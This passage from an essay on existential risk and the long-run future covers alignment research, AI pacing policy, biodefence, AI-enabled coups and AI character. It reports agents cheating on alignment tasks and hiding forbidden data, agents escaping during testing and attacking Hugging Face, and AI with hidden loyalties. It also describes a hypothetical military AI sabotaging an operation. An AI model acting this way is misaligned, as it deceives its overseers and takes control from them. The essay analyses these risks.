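The calculation also assumes that efforts to prevent catastrophe work equally well in both kinds of world, but badly run worlds might, for example, ignore safety research. If a project would prevent 10% of the catastrophes in well-run worlds and only 1% in badly run ones, the expected value of the futures it saves would be 7.2%, much closer to the original 10%. Trammell's argument is a good reason to give survival work somewhat less credit. But the fivefold reduction comes from numbers MacAskill chose to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured the real correlation.

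### Who else will pay for survival?

A dollar usually achieves more on a problem that few people are working on, because the best opportunities are still open. MacAskill guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on S. *The case for trying to make good futures better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on near-best futures, but says that work with other aims, such as campaigning for justice, may help too.

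MacAskill also expects the gap to persist, because most people don't want to die. US government agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Applying this figure to the whole population, he concludes that Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he thinks their spending will rise as the dangers become obvious, while hardly anyone will ever demand that distant star systems be put to their best use.

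In Tremlett's symposium, Christopher Clay doubted that the government's figure reflects what the public wants. He noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett added that the United States would pay much more than the official figure to free a few hostages, and probably much less for some cheap ways of saving lives. He thought officials use the figure to choose between ordinary projects, and that it has no clear meaning when applied to the end of humanity.

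These are strong objections to the trillion-dollar figure, but MacAskill's conclusion doesn't depend on it. He only needs people to care more about their own survival than about the distant future, which seems safe to assume. A bigger difficulty is that this preference also makes survival work easier. OscarD, another participant, pointed out that an effort to prevent extinction will have more allies. If a small campaign can persuade a government to spend billions it was already inclined to spend, the campaign may be an excellent use of money because so many people care about the result.

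Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend those billions even if the far future is given no weight. They use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% risk per century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

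They then assess a package of measures against all three dangers:

1. The package would take less than $400 billion over a decade, and they think it would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
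4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pass the test on their benefits alone. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

Tremlett's criticism applies less strongly here than to MacAskill's argument, because Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life for the purpose he described, to compare government projects. The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which they defend mainly by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points,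 or a thirtieth of the risk per decade. But if Ord's figures are ten times too high, it would have to remove a third of the risk to break even.

Their case for pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 did $16 trillion of damage to the United States, by one estimate. Lowering the annual chance of another pandemic on that scale by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in their package would cost.

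Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis and nothing more extreme. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly important would have reason to cut pensions and health care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley also expect a cost-benefit policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as the more extreme one, because the most effective measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway and further spending brings steeply diminishing returns.

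If governments adopted such a policy, they would use up the cheap ways of preventing extinction, and longtermists' own money would probably do more good on F. But governments have been slow to adopt one. Few people campaign for a safer world, because each campaigner bears the full burden of the effort and receives only a tiny part of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists are well suited to campaigning because they care enough to do it anyway. If the public will eventually pay for survival, longtermists therefore also have a reason to help make that happen sooner.

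Cost-benefit analysis gives much less support to trajectory work. It would support preventing a coup that threatened people alive today, but not slightly improving how people use other galaxies. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that improve humanity's long-term prospects without doing much for the present generation. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They think governments should fund such goods only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. Contributions of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, so advocates of better futures would only need people to care a little.

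### Can anyone raise F?

MacAskill thinks the case for work on F is most likely to fail on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort brings. He guesses that F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than S. One reason is that a single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but governments would have to agree on rules about space or the rights of AI systems. People may also oppose a change that is good for the far future but bad for them. For example, they might refuse to give AI systems any rights because they profit from the systems' labour.

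Timing is another difficulty. Some questions about F will arise only after AI has become very powerful. By then, AI systems may be able to do the research much faster, and work that people do now may turn out to be irrelevant. Other questions may arise too soon for a new field to help answer them. AI safety took many years to develop, and a new field will be of little use if superintelligence arrives first. MacAskill thinks the most neglected areas look better if AGI is at least three years away.

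David Manheim is more pessimistic in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025). He argues that researchers know the likely causes of extinction and have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating the dangers, but that nobody has a comparable list for the quality of the future. He also raises the problem of cluelessness, since he expects most attempts to improve the far future to help in some plausible futures and harm in others.

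Nick Laing, replying to Manheim, listed movements that did make the future better, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and free HIV treatment. Most succeeded by changing a law or social norm at the time. They are good examples of deliberate progress, but they are too recent to show that anyone can affect the world a million years from now.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, answered with a version of the lock-in argument, in which developers shape the far future through powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals. Manheim replied that giving powerful AI well-understood goals is AI alignment, which most people already regard as work on existential risk. He added that powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome unless alignment research makes much more progress first.

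Manheim is right that John's argument mainly supports alignment. That argument does little to show whether people can improve the future through education, laws or moral persuasion.

MacAskill also argues more generally that promising problems are unlikely to be extremely intractable. Suppose that each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress, and that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original resources. He thinks problems this hard usually have an obvious obstacle, such as a law of physics or the lack of any plan for solving them, and he sees no such obstacle to improving F.

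This argument holds only if more effort brings at least some progress. Manheim objects that extra effort may be as likely to make the future worse as better, in which case a thousand times the resources would achieve nothing in expectation. The argument therefore works best for projects that would fairly clearly make the future better, such as preventing a coup.

MacAskill finds the history of AI safety more persuasive. About a decade ago, preventing AI takeover seemed so speculative that there were almost no organisations to work for or donate to, and he was sceptical himself. Research and new organisations then made the problem more tractable, and he expects the same to happen with better futures. The example is encouraging, but people remember AI safety because the field grew, and they are less likely to remember fields that attracted a few researchers and never found anything useful to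 do.

MacAskill thinks the greater neglect of F and its lower tractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, his estimate of scale would then make work on F about 100 times as valuable as work on S at the margin. He concludes only that F is "at least in the same ballpark" as S, and that caution seems right. The factor of 100 is uncertain, and if F were a thousand times less tractable than S, rather than ten to a hundred times, work on S could be more valuable.

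The forum user jackva thought the debate was of little practical use, because few projects predictably affect only extinction or only the quality of the future. Maxime Riché made a similar point to Manheim about alignment, which can count as either kind of work, though the same project is equally tractable whichever label it gets. A funder choosing between an alignment grant and a grant to prevent AI-assisted coups would do better to estimate how much each would change both S and F than to decide first which variable matters more.

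## What are the main levers against near-term extinction?

The two leading candidates for causing human extinction in the near term are a misaligned AI that takes control of the world and an engineered pathogen. Alignment research, independent evaluation of AI systems and slower AI development could all help prevent a takeover. Biodefence could stop someone from making a deadly pathogen, or keep enough people alive for humanity to survive if they did.

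### Technical alignment

Technical alignment is research into how to give AI systems the goals people intend and how to check that they have them. An AI that doesn't want control won't try to seize it, so if alignment works, human survival won't depend on whether a misaligned AI would spare people.

Human researchers may not finish this work before much more powerful systems arrive, and some developers hope that AI can do a large part of it. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this idea by giving agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model ten known failures to fix. These included deception, power seeking, and obeying harmful requests disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They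 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of a model's improvement on three to five tests, so they couldn't do well by neglecting one. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

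For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 per hour in computing, while the humans were paid $150.

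This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about the failures that could lead to a takeover. A system that hid its goals until it was powerful enough to act on them might pass every test. Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to conceal the use of forbidden test data. The researchers could catch this because another AI checked the agents' code against fixed rules, which much of alignment research lacks.

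*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) develops this objection. Even if the AIs doing alignment research never sabotage it, they could produce a convincing case that a system is safe, with errors that neither humans nor other AIs notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system while believing it was safe. That would be worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can still stop.

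### Independent evaluation

Outside evaluators might catch a misaligned system before it can take control. They can also check whether a company is keeping its safety promises, which its competitors need to know if they are going to slow down too. The best evidence for their value comes from the Hugging Face attack, where METR and Redwood reconstructed what hundreds of agents had done. But they did this after the attack, at OpenAI's invitation, so the case doesn't show that outside evaluators would have prevented the attack.

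In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, though Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were giving them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

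Mowshowitz also doubted that audits and risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. An evaluator who finds a problem needs the power to stop the project, or at least an agreement that someone else will. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes one such agreement, in which developers would pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators face the same measurement problem as alignment researchers, and OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

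### Slowing AI development

Delaying AI gives alignment researchers time to reduce the chance that it is misaligned, and gives governments time to prepare defences. Without this work, delay only postpones the danger.

In July 2026, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for government support for an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide. An earlier plan from the group had countries coordinate before seriously regulating AI at home, but the group later suggested that starting with domestic rules might be better.

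Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his September essay. AI had started to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
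3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

He thought an extra year or two, used for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

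#### What developers and governments have done since

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, "at a real competitive cost", according to its essay *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and safeguards that developers must demonstrate before passing each threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, the essay doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

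Amodei (2026) outlines a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main elements. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using advanced models, admit embedded evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block models that failed independent tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

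Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company stopped releasing models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

Governments have done less. The White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. But in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that US legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligence.

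The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary wait far too short. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down slightly when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI might pass through six more generations of Claude before reaching a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

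#### The case against slowing down

The most common objection is that a less careful rival would get ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Amodei shares some of the worry about rivals. He calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make the danger manageable. An agreement that included China would answer the objection better, but each side would need a way to verify the other's compliance, such as tracking AI chips.

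Elon Musk doubted that research would slow at all, though he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would limit its misuse but do much less to prevent a takeover, because models can escape during internal testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did at OpenAI.

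Others think the companies are exaggerating. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, so it had reasons to make its products sound powerful. But we can't judge the pace of AI progress from Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* traces much of the disagreement over pacing to different expectations about how fast AI is improving.

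Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. In the extreme case where powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lose 60 million lives, which equals the expected toll of a 0.75% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. So even someone who gives no weight to future generations should accept a year's delay if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 percentage points.

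Nobody has tried a long, coordinated slowdown, so there is no direct evidence that it would reduce the risk. A badly designed slowdown could do harm. For example, if companies stopped training models but kept buying chips, capabilities might jump when training resumed. The strongest argument for slowing down now is that extra time has become more useful. Agents that can test 150 alignment methods in two days could do a lot with six months, at least on problems they can measure.

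### Stopping a dangerous pathogen from being made

Safeguards on AI models aim to keep someone who wants to kill everyone with a pathogen from using the models to learn how to make it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and can add separate filters that block suspicious questions and answers. Jailbreaks are the obvious weakness. Chen and colleagues tested models with harmful requests disguised by strings of odd text, role-play and rewording, and the agents in their study found training methods that made a small model more resistant to these disguised requests.

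Such safeguards can't control a model that people are free to download, because users can train it to stop refusing. They also do little to stop an expert who already has the knowledge. In June 2026, Amodei called for a law requiring developers to test their models for biological weapons risks and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Testing shows which models need safeguards, but developers still have to build them.

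DNA synthesis screening applies at the next step, when an attacker may need to order genetic material from a manufacturer. The manufacturer can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. An attacker could get around this by using a supplier that doesn't screen, splitting the order among several suppliers, or buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

AI can also help disguise the order. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that protein-design software could rewrite known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them, and that updated programs caught most of the altered versions. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so this is only indirect evidence about pandemics. But it suggests that screening will fail against new designs unless developers keep updating it.

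Screening is also a poor defence against mirror bacteria, because their makers would have to build the mirror-image molecules themselves. In 2024 biologists called for a halt to efforts to create these bacteria, which would stop the work at a much earlier stage if everyone observed it.

### Keeping people alive after a release

If prevention fails, early detection can keep a pathogen from infecting most of humanity unnoticed. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything spreading quickly, including new pathogens. If infections double every week, an alarm when one person in 10,000 is infected, instead of one in 100, gives nearly seven extra weeks. That matters most against a "stealth" pathogen, which spreads before its victims become ill. But the extra weeks only help if people have some way to protect themselves.

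A good respirator works against almost any airborne pathogen, so manufacturers can produce it years before anyone knows what the threat is. The highest common American filter grade must stop at least 99.97% of test particles. If the workers who supply food, water and electricity had reusable respirators, the rest of the population could stay at home for months. The filters are well proven, but masks leak around the edges, people have to take them off to eat, and a stockpile helps little if it can't reach people in time.

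Far-UVC light could protect people indoors from airborne microbes without requiring them to wear anything. This ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the outer layers of human skin and eyes, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Laboratory tests show that it inactivates airborne microbes quickly, but there is much less evidence on how much it reduces infections in ordinary buildings, where people also catch diseases at close range. The lamps can also produce ozone, so the rooms need ventilation.

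Respirators and far-UVC should work against mirror bacteria even if vaccines and existing antibiotics don't, because filters trap particles by their physical properties and ultraviolet light damages normal and mirror-image molecules alike. But respirators and far-UVC wouldn't save crops in open fields, so survivors of an outbreak would also need protected food.

Refuges, where a small group could shelter and later rebuild, keep a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone from killing everyone. Many remote communities might survive an ordinary pandemic anyway, so refuges add the most protection against a pathogen that persists in soil and water, or an attacker who hunts down survivors. To protect against a stealth pathogen, some people would have to already be inside, because nobody would know when to seal the refuge. No group has shown that it could live sealed off for as long as a mirror-bacteria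 disaster might require.

MacAskill notes that a single funder could pay for bunkers or far-UVC lamps. But one company that slows its AI development may achieve little unless others do the same.

### Which lever comes first?

Extinction after an AI takeover is probably a larger risk than extinction from engineered pathogens, so alignment is the leading candidate. The next table shows how that could change. It keeps the 12.8% chance of takeover from the earlier worked example and varies both the chance that people then die out and the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens. The last two columns show how many percentage points extinction risk would fall if each danger were halved.

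| Extinction if AI takes over | Extinction from engineered pathogens | Gain from halving takeover risk | Gain from halving pathogen risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3% | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 3.3% | 1.6 | 1.65 |

Biodefence comes out ahead in the third row, where an AI catastrophe would usually leave survivors and the pathogen risk matches the tournament experts' estimate. The last row counts all of Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics as extinction risk, which probably overstates that risk.

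The table is based on the assumption that halving each risk is equally difficult. In the first row, biodefence would be the better investment only if cutting pathogen risk by a given proportion took less than about a tenth of the resources needed to cut AI risk by the same proportion. That is possible, since manufacturers already know how to make respirators and nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. But returns to biodefence also diminish, so even if it is the best use of the next billion dollars, it may not be the best use of the next hundred billion.

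The two routes also overlap. An AI that was only slightly stronger than humanity might use an engineered virus to remove opposition. Biodefence such as respirators and clean indoor air would make that takeover less deadly, and perhaps less likely to succeed. It would be nearly useless against an AI already in secure control, which could take away the equipment. Slower AI development helps on both routes. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in his introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement*, mentions better security around biological laboratories as one use for the extra time.

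If extinction means that neither humans nor AI survive, alignment no longer ranks first, because an AI that took over would survive. The main danger is then a pathogen that kills everyone before AI systems can maintain their own power stations and chip factories, which makes biodefence the natural priority. Tobias Häberli, commenting on Hutchinson's post, described a new biodefence fellowship at his organisation as more singularly focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. Someone who defines extinction this way could still rank alignment above biodefence overall, because a takeover would determine who controls the future.

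Alignment is the only measure against AI takeover that removes the danger. But slowing AI development may be more urgent if researchers would otherwise run out of time to solve alignment. Independent evaluation helps show whether they have solved it.

Some of these measures also protect the long-run future from threats that leave people alive. Hutchinson's examples are pausing AI, which allows time to prepare for dictatorship as well as extinction, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, who could expose a planned coup as well as a dangerous model. Alignment helps humans stay in control, but an AI that reliably obeys its owner could also help that owner seize power. A slowdown carries a similar risk if the body enforcing it gains control over the most powerful systems. Respirators and far-UVC lamps do little to improve a future in which humanity would have survived anyway, but they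 don't give anyone power over others.

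## What are the main levers on the long-run trajectory?

Most proposals for improving the futures in which humanity survives would change who has power over others, or how they use it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) sets out about a dozen. Some would change who holds power, and others would change what AI systems value. The rest would improve how societies make decisions, or postpone irreversible ones. MacAskill, who wrote the paper, warns that he hasn't examined the ideas in depth and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

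### Stopping a few people from seizing permanent power

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses the failed Soviet coup of August 1991 to show how much can depend on whether people obey an order. Hardliners trying to take over the government ordered a special forces unit, the Alpha Group, to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The unit's commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

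If AI systems replaced soldiers, police and officials, plotters would only need to control the systems. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Forethought summarises, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers:

- A leader could use AI systems that are loyal to him personally rather than to the institution he heads.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, which would behave normally until that person needed it.
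- A small group, such as the executives of an AI company, could keep for themselves a system that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

A regime that took power in this way could also use AI to keep it indefinitely.

Developers can train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, test it for hidden loyalties, and secure it so that even senior executives have limited access. Governments can buy military AI from several companies and have more than one branch oversee it. They can also require companies to disclose enough for outsiders to notice a danger.

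These rules have to cover the systems an AI builds as well as its own actions. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI to set up a new regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. The AI itself follows the law, but nobody has forbidden it to build AI systems that don't, so it does as he asks.

Using several suppliers also makes it less likely that all of an army's AI is compromised, but more likely that some of it is. Suppose each supplier's system has a 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty, independent of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all the army's AI is compromised. With three, that chance falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one system is compromised rises to 14%. If all three suppliers built on the same underlying model, the army would lose much of the protection.

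AI companies could adopt most of these safeguards now, and defence ministries could write them into contracts. The evidence for the danger is indirect, since nobody has staged a coup with AI soldiers. Hidden loyalties, like misaligned goals, are hard to test for.

A more basic problem is that the safeguards would limit the power of the executives and leaders who have to adopt them. Their employees may be able to pressure them to do so. Forethought points out that AI researchers have influence because companies compete to hire them, but that they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

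An elected leader could also dismantle democracy gradually. Forethought suggests giving citizens superintelligent AI advisers that could tell them how to keep their share of power. Good advice would help people notice the danger, but it wouldn't restore the leverage they lose when the economy and the army no longer depend on them.

#### Power between countries

Forethought argues that a company or country that built superintelligence could become something like a world government without planning to. It would have to decide whose instructions the AI follows, and its governing board would probably have the final say. If AI came to do more than 99% of the world's work, that board would decide what happened next, including whether to give power back to everyone else.

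MacAskill therefore prefers a project shared by several countries, or a single country that divides power widely. He argued in the 2026 interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor. Other countries could gain bargaining power by supplying what the leader needs. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, and they could build more data centres and advanced factories.

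But building up several centres of AI development could intensify an arms race. A country with close rivals may be less willing to slow down for safety than one with a large lead, because it could be overtaken. Measures that prevent a single country from dominating could therefore make an AI takeover more likely.

A war or pandemic that killed billions could also affect who holds power later. MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic than we should have expected, so if a catastrophe destroyed today's democracies, new ones might not replace them. He also expects the survivors to be less trusting and less open-minded. If he is right, biodefence has some long-run value even where humanity would have survived without it. But a catastrophe could also lead to better political institutions. The Second World War was followed by the founding of the United Nations and lasting democracies in West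 Germany and Japan.

### Shaping what AI systems value

Forethought distinguishes five ways to make AI safe.

| Approach | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | The AI wants to do good | It tries to improve its moral views over time |
| Corrigibility | The AI accepts correction | It pursues a goal only in ways its user approves of |
| Control | The AI can't do harm even if it tries | Other AI systems watch it and report suspicious behaviour |
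| Modesty | The AI would gain little from taking over | It dislikes risk, or cares little about distant rewards |
| Incentives | Taking over would cost the AI more than it gained | It receives payment for its work, and other systems would resist a takeover |

Corrigibility and control help people stop an AI from doing harm, but they leave decisions about the future to whoever gives the AI its orders. Value alignment could also improve those decisions, because leaders will probably rely heavily on AI advisers. An adviser with good values might question a reckless plan that an obedient one would help carry out.

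Giving AI good values could help even if AI took over. A misaligned AI that had picked up some good values might leave people a free society on Earth and use distant galaxies for something worthwhile. One with worse values might fill those galaxies with worthless objects, or torture simulations of its enemies. AI's values would also matter if a pandemic killed everyone and AI carried on without us.

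MacAskill and Davidson use "character" to mean the stable dispositions that guide how an AI acts when a situation is ambiguous or ethically important. People disagree about how far an AI should simply obey. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert of incoming American missiles. Protocol required him to report an attack, which would very likely have led to nuclear retaliation. He correctly judged the alert to be false and didn't pass it on, but an AI that followed the protocol exactly would have reported it.

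But an AI that acts on its own judgement can cause serious trouble. In another of MacAskill and Davidson's examples, a military AI reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the army switches to a rival's model that does whatever it is told. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that clear rules, agreed in advance by both political parties, might have avoided the dispute. They don't claim that ethical AI is always better than obedient AI.

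#### Would the choice last?

A few companies can change AI character today, and some already publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's model spec. These changes could have lasting effects if AI character determined the outcome of a coup or constitutional crisis, or if each generation of AI helped train the next.

But competition could erase the differences. If customers prefer flattering or fully obedient AI, companies that offer something else may lose business. Users can also ignore an AI's advice, trick it, or, if they have access to the model, retrain it.

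MacAskill and Davidson reply that companies still have some freedom in how their AI behaves. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok behave differently, and all have survived. Markets also put little pressure on how an AI behaves in rare situations, because customers don't choose a chatbot for what it would do during a coup. Public expectations might be self-sustaining. People used to AI that refuses unethical requests may be horrified by AI that doesn't, while people who see AI as a tool may resent any refusal.

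The point about rare situations is their best reply, because a company could add a refusal to help with coups with almost no downside. There is little evidence for broader benefits. They report hearing from alignment researchers that good character training helps models behave well in new situations, which is encouraging but secondhand.

#### The danger of fixing mistaken values

Training an AI to enforce today's common morality could make our present moral mistakes hard to correct, just as an AI trained to enforce the common morality of 1800 might have defended slavery.

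MacAskill would prefer AI that is uncertain about morality and wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. An AI with a somewhat mistaken method of moral reasoning might correct it, while an AI with somewhat mistaken values will usually try to preserve them. A good enough method may also be easier to achieve than good enough values.

He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy. Building them could also be unsafe, because an AI that revises its own moral views could reach a conclusion its developers think is terrible, and might resist correction if it were sure it was right. For now, it seems safer to use reflective AI as an adviser than to give it the power to act on its conclusions.

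Uncertainty about whether AI should be obedient or ethical also reduces the expected value of pushing in either direction. This uncertainty matters less for traits that are useful either way, such as honesty and refusing to help someone seize power.

### Better advice and better voting

Even if nobody seizes power and AI is well behaved, people can make disastrous decisions together. Forethought recommends developing AI that helps people deliberate, such as systems that check facts, make forecasts, advise politicians or help negotiators find a deal. These systems would have a lasting effect by improving the few decisions that become permanent.

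Companies and charities could build these tools now. An independent agency could rate AI models on whether they leave users with more accurate beliefs, and mark models down for statements that are true but misleading. Donors could also buy large amounts of AI computing time for research on humanity's long-term problems as soon as the systems are good enough to do it.

MacAskill thinks people are more likely to trust AI advice too little than too much. Governments in particular may be slow to adopt it because of procurement rules and privacy concerns. But AI good enough to improve people's reasoning may also be good enough to manipulate it, and users would find it hard to tell whether they were being helped or manipulated. Developers will build many AI advice tools for profit anyway, so a donor's money matters only if it makes the tools arrive sooner or work better.

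Voting rules could improve too. Under the plurality rule, each voter names one candidate, and whoever gets the most votes wins. If 60% of voters dislike one candidate but split evenly between two others, the disliked candidate wins with 40%. Under approval voting, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so the 60% could support both alternatives.

Researchers have recommended better voting methods for decades, but MacAskill knows of no major institution that has adopted much of what they learned. Changing the rules changes who wins, so those who won under the old rules tend to resist. This suggests that voting rules last but are hard to change. New institutions, such as a body to govern AI or space, are a better opportunity because nobody yet has a position in them to protect.

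### Digital beings

MacAskill expects almost all future minds to be digital, because they can multiply quickly, live in places where humans can't, and travel between stars more easily. If a million digital citizens doubled every month, they would outnumber the 8 billion people alive today in about 13 months. The legal status of digital minds could therefore affect most of the lives ever lived.

A government could treat digital beings as software, or it could give them full voting rights. It could also choose a middle option without the vote, such as protecting them from suffering or letting them own themselves and earn wages. It would have to decide, too, whether an uploaded human counts as a human or a digital being.

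Some of these decisions may come soon. Companies are already legal persons, and there may be economic reasons to give AI agents similar rights. Early arrangements could last if AI enforced them indefinitely, or if owners got used to the profits from AI labour and refused to give them up.

AI companies can hire people to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has done, and governments can include general principles in their policies. MacAskill thinks the discussion has focused on whether AI is conscious and could suffer, and has neglected economic and political rights. Given humanity's record, he doubts that people will take the issue seriously enough. He also expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights.

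But no one knows whether digital beings would be conscious, and granting them rights too early could be dangerous. A misaligned AI that could own property and hire people might gain power without breaking any law. On the other hand, an AI with wages and legal protection would have more to lose from a failed takeover.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Since a philosopher who has spent years on the question doesn't know, it seems better to adopt temporary protections than to campaign for a permanent settlement.

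### Rules for space

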